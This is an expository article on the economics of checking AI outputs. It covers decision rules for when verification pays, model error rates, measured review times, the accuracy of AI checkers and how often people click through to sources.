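# The economics of verifying AI outputs and who pays the checking cost

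## The parties, the terms and the basic calculation

Verifying an AI output means checking it against evidence outside the output to find out whether it is right. A traveller can verify a chatbot's account of a refund policy by reading the policy itself, and a programmer can verify a model's code by running it against a set of tests. An attempt can miss an error, and every attempt takes somebody's time, money or attention, which make up the verification cost.

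The checking cost matters because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes produce hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or that their source does not support. A hallucination can be as fluent and confident as a correct answer, so a second reading may not expose it. In MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), Christian Catalini, a researcher at MIT, describes a race between two cost curves, in which the cost of automated work is plunging while the time a person needs to check it hardly changes. If nobody spends that time, somebody has to live with the errors, and that is often not the person who would have done the checking.

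### One answer and five parties

Suppose a homeowner asks the chatbot on a hardware retailer's website whether a certain sealant will hold on a hot-water pipe. The chatbot says it will, but the sealant is suitable only for cold water. She buys it and forwards the answer to her plumber, who uses it to seal the joint. A few weeks later, the joint leaks through the ceiling of the flat below.

The developer is the company that built the language model. It can test the model on thousands of questions before release and learn how often it errs, but it never sees this question in advance and may not have the data sheet for this sealant. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that offers the model's outputs to others. It stocks the product and has the data sheet. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on such chatbots,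 says that before an answer goes out, a deployer can make the system draw its answers from a trusted set of documents (retrieval-augmented generation) or have staff review some of the answers. "Producer" covers both developer and deployer where the difference does not matter, and a company that offers its own model in its own app is both.

The homeowner is the user, who asks for the output and receives it first. She can check it by looking up the data sheet or ringing the shop. Her plumber is a recipient, someone the user passes the output to. He may need only a glance at the tube to check it, but he may also assume that she already has. The neighbour downstairs is a third party, who took no part in this and cannot check the answer because he does not know it exists.

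The same check can take much more effort for one of these people than for another. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline's chatbot misled a customer while the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal held the airline responsible.

### Doubting, checking and relying

Suppose the homeowner finds the answer odd but, with the plumber due in an hour, forwards it anyway. She is skeptical, meaning she recognises that the output may be wrong, and she relies on it, meaning she lets it affect what she does, but she hasn't verified it. If she had bought a different sealant instead, she would have been skeptical without verifying the output or relying on it. If she had checked the answer against the data sheet for a different version of the product, found no problem and gone ahead, she would have tried to verify it and failed.

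Blanchard and colleagues draw these distinctions because research often conflates them. Their table classifies all 18 studies as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. An experiment that records only that people acted on a wrong answer doesn't show whether they never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. These failures need different remedies, since a warning might help people who never doubted the answer but would do little for someone who checked in the wrong place.

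### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, *L* the loss that catching it avoids, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the person pays *c* for certain and still suffers the loss when the check misses, which adds *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The difference between the two gives the rule. A check is worth making, for the person deciding, when

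*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 5% of answers like the homeowner's are wrong, and a wrong one will cost her $200 for new materials and a second visit from the plumber. Spending ten minutes with the data sheet would reveal the error 80% of the time and, at $30 an hour, would cost her $5. Checking would save her an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8, which is more than $5, so she should check. If only 2% of answers are wrong, the average saving falls to $3.20 and she should not. The break-even point is an error rate of about 3.1%.

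Even at a 5% error rate, nineteen in twenty checks are of correct answers, and each of them also costs $5. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that pass work to one another, makes the same point about automated checks, which use paid computation whether or not anything is wrong. It also states the rule more exactly for checks of different depths: the cost of each further level should not exceed the additional expected loss it prevents. Suppose a more thorough check costs the homeowner $9 in total and catches 95% of errors. It prevents $9.50 in expected losses, which is more than it costs. But it costs $4 more than the simple check and prevents only $1.50 more in expected losses, so she does better to stop at the data sheet.

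All four quantities are less fixed than the example suggests. *Detection and cost* tend to rise together. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who catches the obvious errors at first look but can find the rest only by more expensive methods, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert. In that model, the worker must also redo the task after finding an error, which reduces *L*. If finding the right sealant takes the homeowner another $40 of effort, catching the error saves her $160 instead of $200, and the check gains $6.40.

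Detection also depends on the length of the output. If a document has 10 claims and two are false, a reader who checks five at random will find at least one false claim 78% of the time. If it has 80 claims and two are false, five checks will find at least one only 12% of the time. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many claims a reader must check to be at least 80% confident that a document that passes is sound. If half of all documents are sound and the other half contain two false claims each, the reader must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80.

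The error rate is the hardest of the four to know. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, derives a threshold error rate below which a worker should stop checking altogether, but notes that AI models don't come with a stated error rate. The worker has to estimate it from drafts that somebody has audited, so the decision to stop checking depends on earlier checks. In the paper's model, underestimating the error rate causes a larger loss than overestimating it by the same factor.

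The homeowner can also ignore the answer, and *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) compares that option with verifying and trusting. Suppose that a right answer is worth $50 to her, that a wrong one costs her $200 if she acts on it, and that a $5 check always shows which it is. By the paper's formulas, she should trust an answer that is more than 97.5% likely to be right, ignore one that is less than 10% likely to be right, and verify anything in between. As the price of the check rises, the range in which she should verify shrinks from both ends, and it disappears at $40. At that price or above, she should trust any answer that is at least 80% likely to be right and ignore the rest.

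It is often right not to check. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven language models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping the test was the better choice in 32 of them. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 units but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Models also made the opposite mistake, skipping tests that would have reduced the expected loss by more than they cost. These results are for models, and people may choose differently.

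Finally, *L* is the loss to whoever is deciding. The homeowner counts damage to the neighbour's ceiling only if she cares about it or expects to pay for it.

### What a buyer can judge, and when

How easily a user can fill in these numbers depends on the kind of output. Economists have long classified goods by when buyers learn about their quality. Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished search goods, which the buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge cheaply even after using them. Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples.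 *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that the customer still worries after paying for a repair, since he may have been charged for work that nobody did or that he did not need.

AI outputs fall into all three classes. A reworded email and a quotation linked to its source passage are search goods, because the user can check them before using them. Driving directions, a recipe and a spreadsheet macro are experience goods, because the user finds out whether they work by trying them. A legal memorandum, a diagnosis, a tax opinion or a summary of fifty papers is a credence good for most people who request one. A client who loses in court, for example, may never learn whether the memorandum was bad or the case was weak.

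An output's class depends on the user as well as the output. A summary of a contract is a search good to the lawyer who drafted the contract and a credence good to her client. A piece of code can fall into two classes, because running it shows whether it works but not whether it is secure.

In terms of the rule, a search good has a low *c*. With an experience good, the loss may come before the knowledge, but the user builds up a record from which to estimate *p*. A credence good has neither advantage, yet *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), a set of market experiments with language models, notes rapid adoption in fields that supply such goods. The analogy with the mechanic is imperfect, because the mechanic knows whether the car needed a new gearbox and can profit from the customer's ignorance, while the retailer usually does not know when a chatbot gets the sealant wrong.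 A producer is, however, likely to know better than the user how often its system errs on average.

### How often leading models err

Published tests give outsiders a rough idea of that average. The firm Artificial Analysis asks each model 3,000 factual questions and allows no web search or other tools, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. One result, the "hallucination rate", is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model got right. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore shows how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly.

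Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate in late October 2026 at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore guessed 59% of the time when it did not know the answer, which is different from getting 59% of all questions wrong. Only one other model knew more of the answers.

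For three of the models, simple arithmetic on the firm's October scores gives the shares that a user would rather have:

| Model | Right, of all questions | Guessing rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 20% |

The last column, which excludes partial answers, comes closest to *p* for someone who already has an answer. Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than Argon, but its answers are also much more likely to be wrong. These numbers probably all overstate error rates in everyday use, because the firm has removed questions that had become too easy and many products can search the web.

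Models can be unreliable even on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, they averaged 85.8%. A deployer that tries each question once before launch will tend to overrate its chatbot, and a user who has checked one answer knows less about the next one than she might suppose. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models had already answered wrongly, so the figures do not describe ordinary requests. They do show that errors are unevenly distributed, since 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception questions. A homeowner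 who uploads a photograph of her pipe may face quite a different *p* from one who types out the name of the sealant.

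## What checking costs and whether machines can do it

The homeowner could check her answer for $5 because it contained one claim, which one data sheet settled. Many of the answers people get from language models at work are longer, and their claims depend on one another. Suppose a town official asks a chatbot whether new LED street lights would pay for themselves within six years. Its two-page answer gives a cost of $400,000 and, based on a study of a similar town, savings of $80,000 a year, so the town would recover its money in five years.

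### The steps of a check

Checking those two pages takes several kinds of work. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, lists the steps for scientific papers, and most of them apply here. The official has to find the claims that matter, which are the price, the saving and the payback period. She has to open the study and see whether it reports such a saving. She has to recover the assumptions that the briefing leaves out, such as the price of electricity. Then she has to judge whether the study supports the claim. If the other town paid 30 cents a kilowatt-hour and hers pays 20, it doesn't, because at 20 cents the same lights would save about $53,000 a year and take seven and a half years to pay for themselves. She also has to decide when to stop checking, since the installation price may be wrong too.

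Finding the claims and opening the study might take her ten minutes. If she stopped there, she would pass the briefing, because the study exists and reports the saving. The error is in applying the saving to her town, which she can see only by working out what the saving depends on. Ma argues that the cost of checking tends to be concentrated in this step. A reviewer can often form a first view of whether a paper is new or important from its abstract and knowledge of the field. To find out whether its claims hold, the reviewer has to follow the reasoning through the evidence, methods and assumptions.

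Prose makes this harder. In Ma's account, an author has something like a map in mind of which claims rest on which evidence, but writes it down as a sequence of sentences. The reader has to rebuild the map, and if a model wrote the text, there may never have been one. Everyone who checks the document has to repeat this work. If nine councillors each spent an hour on the briefing, as the official did, the ten of them would have spent ten hours on the same two pages. Ma gives no timings, so this is an argument about who does the work, not an estimate of how long it takes.

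Knowing when to stop checking is also hard. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an essay that the Kansas Press Association republished, Georgia Tech cognitive engineer Karen Feigh observes that people usually know when they have finished writing something. A person who is checking doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like, and so has no clear sign that the job is finished. Any correction needs checking too. Feigh adds that the burden grows when AI helps people produce work they couldn't have evaluated themselves. For example, an official who doesn't know that savings depend on the electricity price could spend all afternoon reading the study and still approve the briefing.

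*Counting the Bandages*, which the discussion of error rates drew on earlier, turns the stopping decision into a formula. Suppose that an error, if there is one, takes *k* minutes to find on average, and that the chance of not yet having found it shrinks exponentially as the search goes on. An error that gets through costs *L* minutes to deal with later, and one that the worker catches costs *R* minutes to fix. With an error rate of *p*, the chance after *V* minutes that an error is present and still hidden is *p* × e^(−*V*/*k*). Another minute of looking finds it with roughly that chance divided by *k*, and finding it saves *L* − *R* minutes. The worker should go on until a minute of looking saves only a minute, which happens when

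*V* = *k* × ln(*p* / *p*₀), where *p*₀ = *k* / (*L* − *R*)

If *p* is below *p*₀, checking isn't worth the time. In the paper's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to fix and ten hours to deal with if it gets through, which puts *p*₀ at about 0.85%. A worker whose drafts are wrong half the time should check each one for 20 minutes. At an error rate of 10% she should check for 12 minutes, and at 1% for less than one. In all three cases, 0.85% of the drafts she passes on will contain an error, because she stops checking when the remaining risk falls to that level. A more accurate model saves her time but doesn't make her finished work more accurate until it is good enough to use unchecked. Making errors twice as quick to find would halve that share. These exact results depend on the exponential search, and they fail in the paper's tests of other search patterns.

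### The two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the cost of checking as the main limit on what AI can add to an economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work.) They give every task two costs. The cost to automate, *c_A*, is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The cost to verify is

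*c_H* = *w*(*S*) × *t* / *S*

*S* is the stock of relevant human experience, and *w*(*S*) is the wage of a person with that much experience. *t* is the feedback latency, meaning the time until the true outcome is known, not the time somebody spends checking. It may be milliseconds for a coding error that stops a program from compiling and years for a venture capital investment. The authors multiply by *t* because they think whoever approves a piece of work remains responsible for it as long as an error could still be undiscovered.

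The cost depends heavily on *t*. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an *S* of 10. If a mistake would show within an hour, verifying the task costs $10. If it would show only after a year, or 8,760 hours, the cost is $87,600, even if the expert can read the work in an afternoon.

At a fixed wage, doubling the verifier's experience, *S*, halves the cost of verification, because an expert can foresee outcomes that a novice has to wait for. But experts also charge more, and in one version of the model pay rises faster than experience. If pay grows with *S* to the power of 1.5, an expert with four times the experience earns eight times as much, so verification costs twice as much.

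A task is cheap to automate if *c_A* is below the human wage, and affordable to verify if *c_H* is below a budget *B*, the most that anyone will pay to have it checked. These two conditions define four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

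Code with good tests would belong in the safe industrial zone. A ten-year corporate strategy could fall into the runaway risk zone, since a model can write one in a minute but nobody will know for years whether it was any good. Growth in computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top. As AI takes over the routine work that junior staff used to learn from, *S* declines and *c_H* rises, which moves tasks from left to right. Catalini and colleagues conclude that the runaway risk zone will grow, and that firms will supply too little verification if left to themselves.

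They assume the shape of both curves without estimating either, and they give no measured values for *S*, *t* or *B*. The closest they come to evidence for the decline in experience is a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That finding is consistent with lost training, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

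Another difficulty is that *t* depends on what means of checking people have, so it can't be determined from the task alone. The homeowner would learn the truth about her sealant when the joint leaked weeks later, but she could have learned it from the data sheet in ten minutes. Catalini and colleagues allow for this by letting records and monitoring tools shorten the latency. The formula also puts the cost of verifying a 300-page calculation near zero if its result comes to light at once, however long the pages take to read. It is more useful for ranking tasks by how long their errors stay hidden than for predicting how much of a working day goes on checking.

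### How long people spend checking

The most direct measurement of checking time comes from screen recordings. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced open-source programmers completed 246 real tasks, with AI tools allowed on some and not on others. The researchers labelled what the programmers were doing in 143 hours of recordings, to within about ten seconds. On the 44 tasks with AI allowed and a usable recording, programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

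That figure understates checking because it leaves out testing and debugging, which had a separate label, even though programmers often check code by running it. It also overstates checking by including cleanup, which is repair. The figure also depends on the programmers and their tools. Three-quarters of the programmers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions, so they spent much of their reviewing time on code they then threw away.

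Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing, at 9% of the longer time, takes about 11 minutes. That is substantial compared with the 19-minute slowdown, although prompting and waiting also took time and writing code took less. METR did not add a verification step to the trial, although Feigh describes it as showing that completion times rose when one was included. The programmers decided how much to use AI and how to check its output. The estimated slowdown also varies with the method. *Counting the Bandages* reanalyses the same tasks and gets 19%, 24% or 34%, depending on how it averages the times and whether it adjusts for slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

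The original trial used AI tools from early 2025. METR began another experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Ten programmers from the original trial were 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits were 4% faster, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR calls the data unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for that reason. The update has no new figure for time spent reviewing, which would now be harder to measure because some programmers work on another task while an AI agent runs and can't easily say how long each task took.

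For office work in general, the best available figure is an upper limit on how much AI can speed up experts who review all its output. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test, compares models with industry experts on realistic tasks from many occupations. OpenAI's announcement said frontier models were roughly 100 times as fast as the experts, but that counts only the time to generate the work. When an expert reviews every output and redoes the ones that fail, GPT-5 made the experts only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if every output were perfect. By that figure, reviewing the work takes about 28% of the time an expert would need to do it from scratch. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but a more accurate successor would face the same limit unless its work were also quicker to review.

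One check can serve many people if they are willing to rely on it. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reports on a university course that used AI to make weekly podcasts, study guides and lists of questions and answers. Producing and verifying each week's set took about 30 minutes, most of it spent checking. Over five weeks that came to 2.5 hours, or about 1.8 minutes per student. In a class of 300, it would have been half a minute per student. The times are one person's own unaudited estimates.

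Surveys give larger numbers and deserve less weight. The business website Tech.co reported in June 2026 that companies lose 26% of the time they save with AI to reviewing and correcting its work. The figure comes from a survey of 300 owners and chief executives of small and medium-sized firms, who reported how many minutes they spend reviewing, editing or fact-checking for every hour of AI use. Tech.co averaged the midpoints of their answer ranges and got about 16 minutes, or 26% of an hour. But that is a share of the time spent using AI, and the share of the time saved depends on how much work the AI replaces. If an hour with a chatbot replaces three hours of work, it saves two hours, and 16 minutes is 13% of the saving. If it replaces 80 minutes of work, it saves 20 minutes, and 16 minutes is 80% of the saving.

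The survey also counts editing, which people do to their own drafts too, and it relies on respondents' impressions. Such impressions can be far off. After METR's 2025 trial, the programmers wrongly believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Tech.co also earns commission on some of the products it links to, including AI tools, although it is hard to say which way that would bias the result.

### Outputs that come with a cheap check

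Some outputs take far less work to check than to produce. Splitting 8,051 into two smaller factors by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, but confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, which is extra information that lets someone verify a result with much less effort than it took to find. *Automation and Validation*, an essay on checking AI output, notes that certificates exist for several kinds of mathematical problem, including optimisation and solving equations. It also suggests that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if there is a way to identify the other 10%.

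Consistency checks are cheaper still, but passing one proves less. An accountant can confirm that payments out equal payments in without learning whether the money went to the right people. The street-light briefing passes such a check too, because $400,000 divided by $80,000 is five.

Software tests are the most familiar case. A programmer writes down what a piece of code should return for certain inputs, and a computer compares the results in seconds. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) lists whether code passes a particular test as cheap to verify and whether it fulfils its specification as costly. Code can pass its tests without fulfilling its specification because the tests don't cover everything the specification requires. If the same model writes both the code and the tests, it may also misread the request the same way in both, and the code will then pass.

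A proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules. People used to avoid writing proofs for these programs because it was slow and expensive, but a model can now write the proof along with the result. The proof assistant is an ordinary program with a small core that specialists have examined for years, so it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the model. A false result would get through only if the model's proof exploited an unknown bug in that core.

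A more likely failure, according to the essay, is proving the wrong thing. Its author examined collision-avoidance software while working for Amazon's drone programme. The software had been formally verified to work if the two aircraft flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, which real aircraft don't do. The computer had checked every step of the reasoning, but a person still had to notice that the assumptions were unrealistic.

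Most documents have no certificate, but their authors could supply something like one. Ma proposes that researchers publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper. It would list the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions separately and record which ones support or contradict which others. The town official would then have found "electricity at 30 cents" as an entry attached to the $80,000, and could have compared it with her own bill in a minute. The author would do extra work once to save work for every reader. Only a prototype exists so far, and Ma doesn't report how much time it saves.

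### Models as referees

The economist Tom Cunningham doubts that checking ordinary prose will stay expensive. He argues that language models have become better at refereeing papers as well as writing them, and may turn out to be relatively better at refereeing. He expects documents to come with a checklist showing that several models have confirmed, for instance, that the factual claims are accurate and the argument is consistent. A legal memorandum would come with verified citations, and a tax return with a check against each relevant rule.

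Cunningham also argues that cheap checking and cheap generation make each other more valuable. He sketches a model in which a person has several ideas of unknown value and pays to learn what each is worth. Suppose each idea is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100, and she can use only one, which she must have checked. If a check costs $12.50, she should stop at the first idea worth more than $50. One idea is then worth $37.50 to her on average, and a supply of ten is worth $50. If a check costs $2, she should hold out for an idea worth more than $80. One idea is then worth $48, and ten are worth about $79. The nine extra ideas add $12.50 when checking is expensive and $31 when it is cheap. On this view, the spread of AI-generated work makes good checking more valuable, so people have more reason to develop it.

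Cunningham predicts this but offers no data on how well models referee. Ma gives two reasons to doubt that better models will be enough. Better generation lets one person produce many more plausible documents, while better verification still has to be applied to each document in turn. And in the tests Ma cites, automated checkers miss many of the significant errors in scientific manuscripts.

People disagree about whether machines can check AI outputs partly because they have different steps of the check in mind. A model can confirm that eighty citations exist in less time than a person needs to confirm one. Judging whether a cited work supports the sentence is harder, and if the answer depends on a fact that isn't in any document, such as what a town pays for electricity, the model can't judge it without that fact.

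### An AI checker with known error rates

Users of AI checkers often assume the verdicts are correct, and few researchers have audited them by hand. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports such an audit for a system that answers questions about European heart-disease guidelines. One model, GPT-5.4, wrote an answer from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, broke the answer into single claims, compared each with five passages retrieved from the guidelines, and marked it as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, up to three times. The researchers ran 160 questions three times under each of four ways of searching the guidelines, for a total of 1,920 runs.

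Writing, checking and correcting together cost only about 1.7 cents a run, but the checker was not very accurate. It refuted 606 claims on its first pass, and the audit found that only 284 of them contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, so the checker was wrong to refute them. The rest were correct according to another source or followed a different version of the guidelines. Between 44.7% and 50.6% of the flags were real errors, depending on the search method.

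False alarms cost money if a person has to look into them. If a doctor who earns $120 an hour spends three minutes on each flag, each flag costs $6. With the best search method, about half the flags were real errors, so each real error takes $12 of the doctor's time, compared with roughly 10 cents of computation. Automating the check makes flags cheap to produce, but most of the cost of acting on them remains.

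Leaving the corrections to the machine avoids that expense but can introduce new errors. Of the 49 genuine errors the checker still flagged in the final answers, 17 came from the correction process. The checker would reject a true claim, and the writing model, told to fix it, could turn it into a false one.

The checker also missed errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors the audit confirmed, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. The true shares are probably lower, because the audit covered only claims that some run had flagged. Masimov and colleagues report that genuine errors remained in just 1.7% of final answers, but that figure excludes errors in claims the checker had accepted. A doctor reviewed 100 of those accepted claims without knowing the verdicts and found five wrong. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated the error rate among accepted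 claims at 3.2%, with a range of 0.7% to 6.7%. That would mean about 450 wrong claims among the 14,274 the checker accepted, or roughly one for every four runs.

None of the five was an invention. In one, the system gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats a minute, while the guideline has 170. A person with the right table open could have settled that in seconds, so the checker's difficulties weren't confined to subtle reasoning. The checker was a small, inexpensive model, and a leading model of late 2026 might well do better. A buyer would need a similar audit to find out, and the study's $51.82 total covers only payments to model providers, not the hours people spent on the audit.

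An AI reviewer can also check too little if it underestimates how often drafts contain errors. *Counting the Bandages* reports a small experiment in which an AI reviewer could check nine figures in a business brief against company filings. When its instructions gave the writer's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When they understated that rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment used a single model, but it suggests that a deployer who overstates the quality of drafts can weaken an automatic check as well as a human one.

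### Shared blind spots

Adding another checker helps most when the checkers fail on different things. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. If their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

0.2² + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8

With a correlation of 0.5 that comes to 12%, three times as many. With a perfect correlation it is 20%, and the other checker raises confidence without catching any more errors.

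Catalini and colleagues' main objection to letting AI verify AI is that a checker similar to the AI that produced the work will approve that AI's mistakes. In their model, automated checking lowers the apparent cost of verification as computing gets cheaper, so more tasks look affordable to verify. They represent the damage from the missed mistakes with a penalty, which they assume is much greater than one but don't estimate.

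The cardiology study gives some evidence of how large the overlap can be. The researchers had another model judge the checker's decisions again. This second model repeated 113 of the checker's 235 false alarms (48%) but refuted only 3.7% of a sample of claims the checker had accepted. If the two models had made their mistakes independently, the second should have repeated the false alarms at roughly the lower rate. The overlap doesn't have to come from similar training, because both models had the same instructions and retrieved passages, and some claims are harder to judge than others. A judge that searched the guidelines itself might have repeated fewer of the mistakes.

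A model might also be lenient with its own work. The new judge in the cardiology study was GPT-5.4, which had also written the answers, yet it confirmed 82% of the genuine errors that the checker had caught. But it was comparing a specific claim with a passage, and a model judging the overall quality of its own draft may be less strict.

Disagreement between models is still useful because it shows which claims a human check is most likely to find wrong. Among the accepted claims that the doctor reviewed, 3 of the 11 that the new judge disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 on which the models agreed. At that second rate, the doctor would have had to read about 130 undisputed claims to find three errors. But the models agreed on 289 of the 300 accepted claims in the sample, so the undisputed claims would contain six or seven errors in total, about twice as many as the disputed ones.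 These counts are small, but they suggest that a hospital that sent only the disputed claims to a doctor would have missed most of the errors.

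## How often people check AI answers

Checking an AI answer can take seconds or hours, and in ordinary use it is optional. Researchers have studied how often people check by tracking their browsing, classifying their conversations with chatbots and asking them. The figures range from 1% to 85%, largely because the studies count different things.

### Clicks on the sources of a search summary

Above the results of many searches, Google shows an AI Overview, a short machine-written summary with links to its sources. Opening one of those links is about the cheapest check there is. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports how often people did so in March 2025, when 900 US adults let the centre track their browsing. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% produced a summary. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of their visits to such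 pages. Pew also compared what people did on pages with and without a summary:

| What the person did next | Page with a summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The fall from 15% to 8% is not itself a fall in checking, because people who see no summary open a page to get the answer, and so see the source whether or not they mean to check anything. Once a summary has given them an answer, opening the page is an extra step.

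Pew's method makes these figures slightly imprecise. The researchers ran each search again in April to see whether it produced a summary, so some participants may have seen a different page. They looked only at the first three sources in each summary, so someone who opened a fourth could count as having left for another site. They treated a session as over once the person had been out of the browser for five seconds, but some people may have come back a minute later to look further.

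Searches that produce summaries also differ from those that don't. Pew found summaries on 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of one- or two-word searches, many of which are probably attempts to reach a particular website. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same click figures, therefore does not claim that summaries cause people to click less.

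A later experiment supports that claim. According to PPC Land, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users and hid AI Overviews from a random group. The researchers write in ProMarket that they observed people for two weeks in early 2026. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and searches without any click rose by 34.5%. The number of searches didn't change, so people don't seem to have replaced the lost clicks with extra searches to check the summary.

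Figures for all Google searches are consistent with this but are weaker evidence about checking. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) reports an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, which found that 68% of US searches from January to April 2026 ended without a click, up from about 60% in 2024. The figures include searches with no AI summary, and SparkToro has changed its data providers and methods over the years. SparkToro also doesn't count a further Google search as a click. The share of searches that led to another search rose by 7.2 percentage points over the same period, and some of those further searches could have been checks.

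Many people may also have had nothing to check because they didn't read the AI summary. In a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 60% of US adults said they ever read AI summaries in search results and 30% said they didn't. People who skip the summary for the ordinary results aren't relying on it, but click data don't distinguish them from people who read the summary and believed it.

### Clicks from ChatGPT

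Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025, while OpenAI was adding web search to ChatGPT. People followed a link to an outside website in 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded visit to an outside website from it during the ten months. The new links had some effect, as the monthly share of sessions with a visit rose from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7%.

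A session is a poor unit for measuring checks, because many sessions contain nothing to look up. Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten an email has no source to open, and ChatGPT answers some factual questions without searching the web. Shi and colleagues note that a session without a visit could also mean that the user gave up on the task or that the browser didn't record where a visit came from. If a lawyer checks a case by copying its name from ChatGPT into a new tab, the records won't show a visit from ChatGPT.

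The researchers couldn't see what people asked, so they inferred the task from the other websites that the household visited within 15 minutes of the session. ChatGPT sessions led to an outside visit 13.6% of the time when they occurred around visits to programming sites, and 12.9% of the time around visits to academic sites. The share was among the lowest around visits to reference sites, even though ChatGPT use is relatively common there. This low share may understate how often people check facts they look up, where a false answer should matter most. These households were already visiting reference sites at about the same time, and some may have been comparing ChatGPT's answer with a page they had reached another way.

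### Checking inside a conversation

Chat transcripts show some of the checking that browsing records miss. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) took 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026 and used another Claude model to mark which of 11 behaviours appeared in each. Users checked facts or claims that mattered in 8.7% of conversations, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%, and pointed out that Claude might be missing context in 20.3%.

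Users checked facts less often when Claude produced something finished, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. They did so in 5.5% of those 1,209 conversations, compared with 9.2% of the other 8,621. With samples this large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

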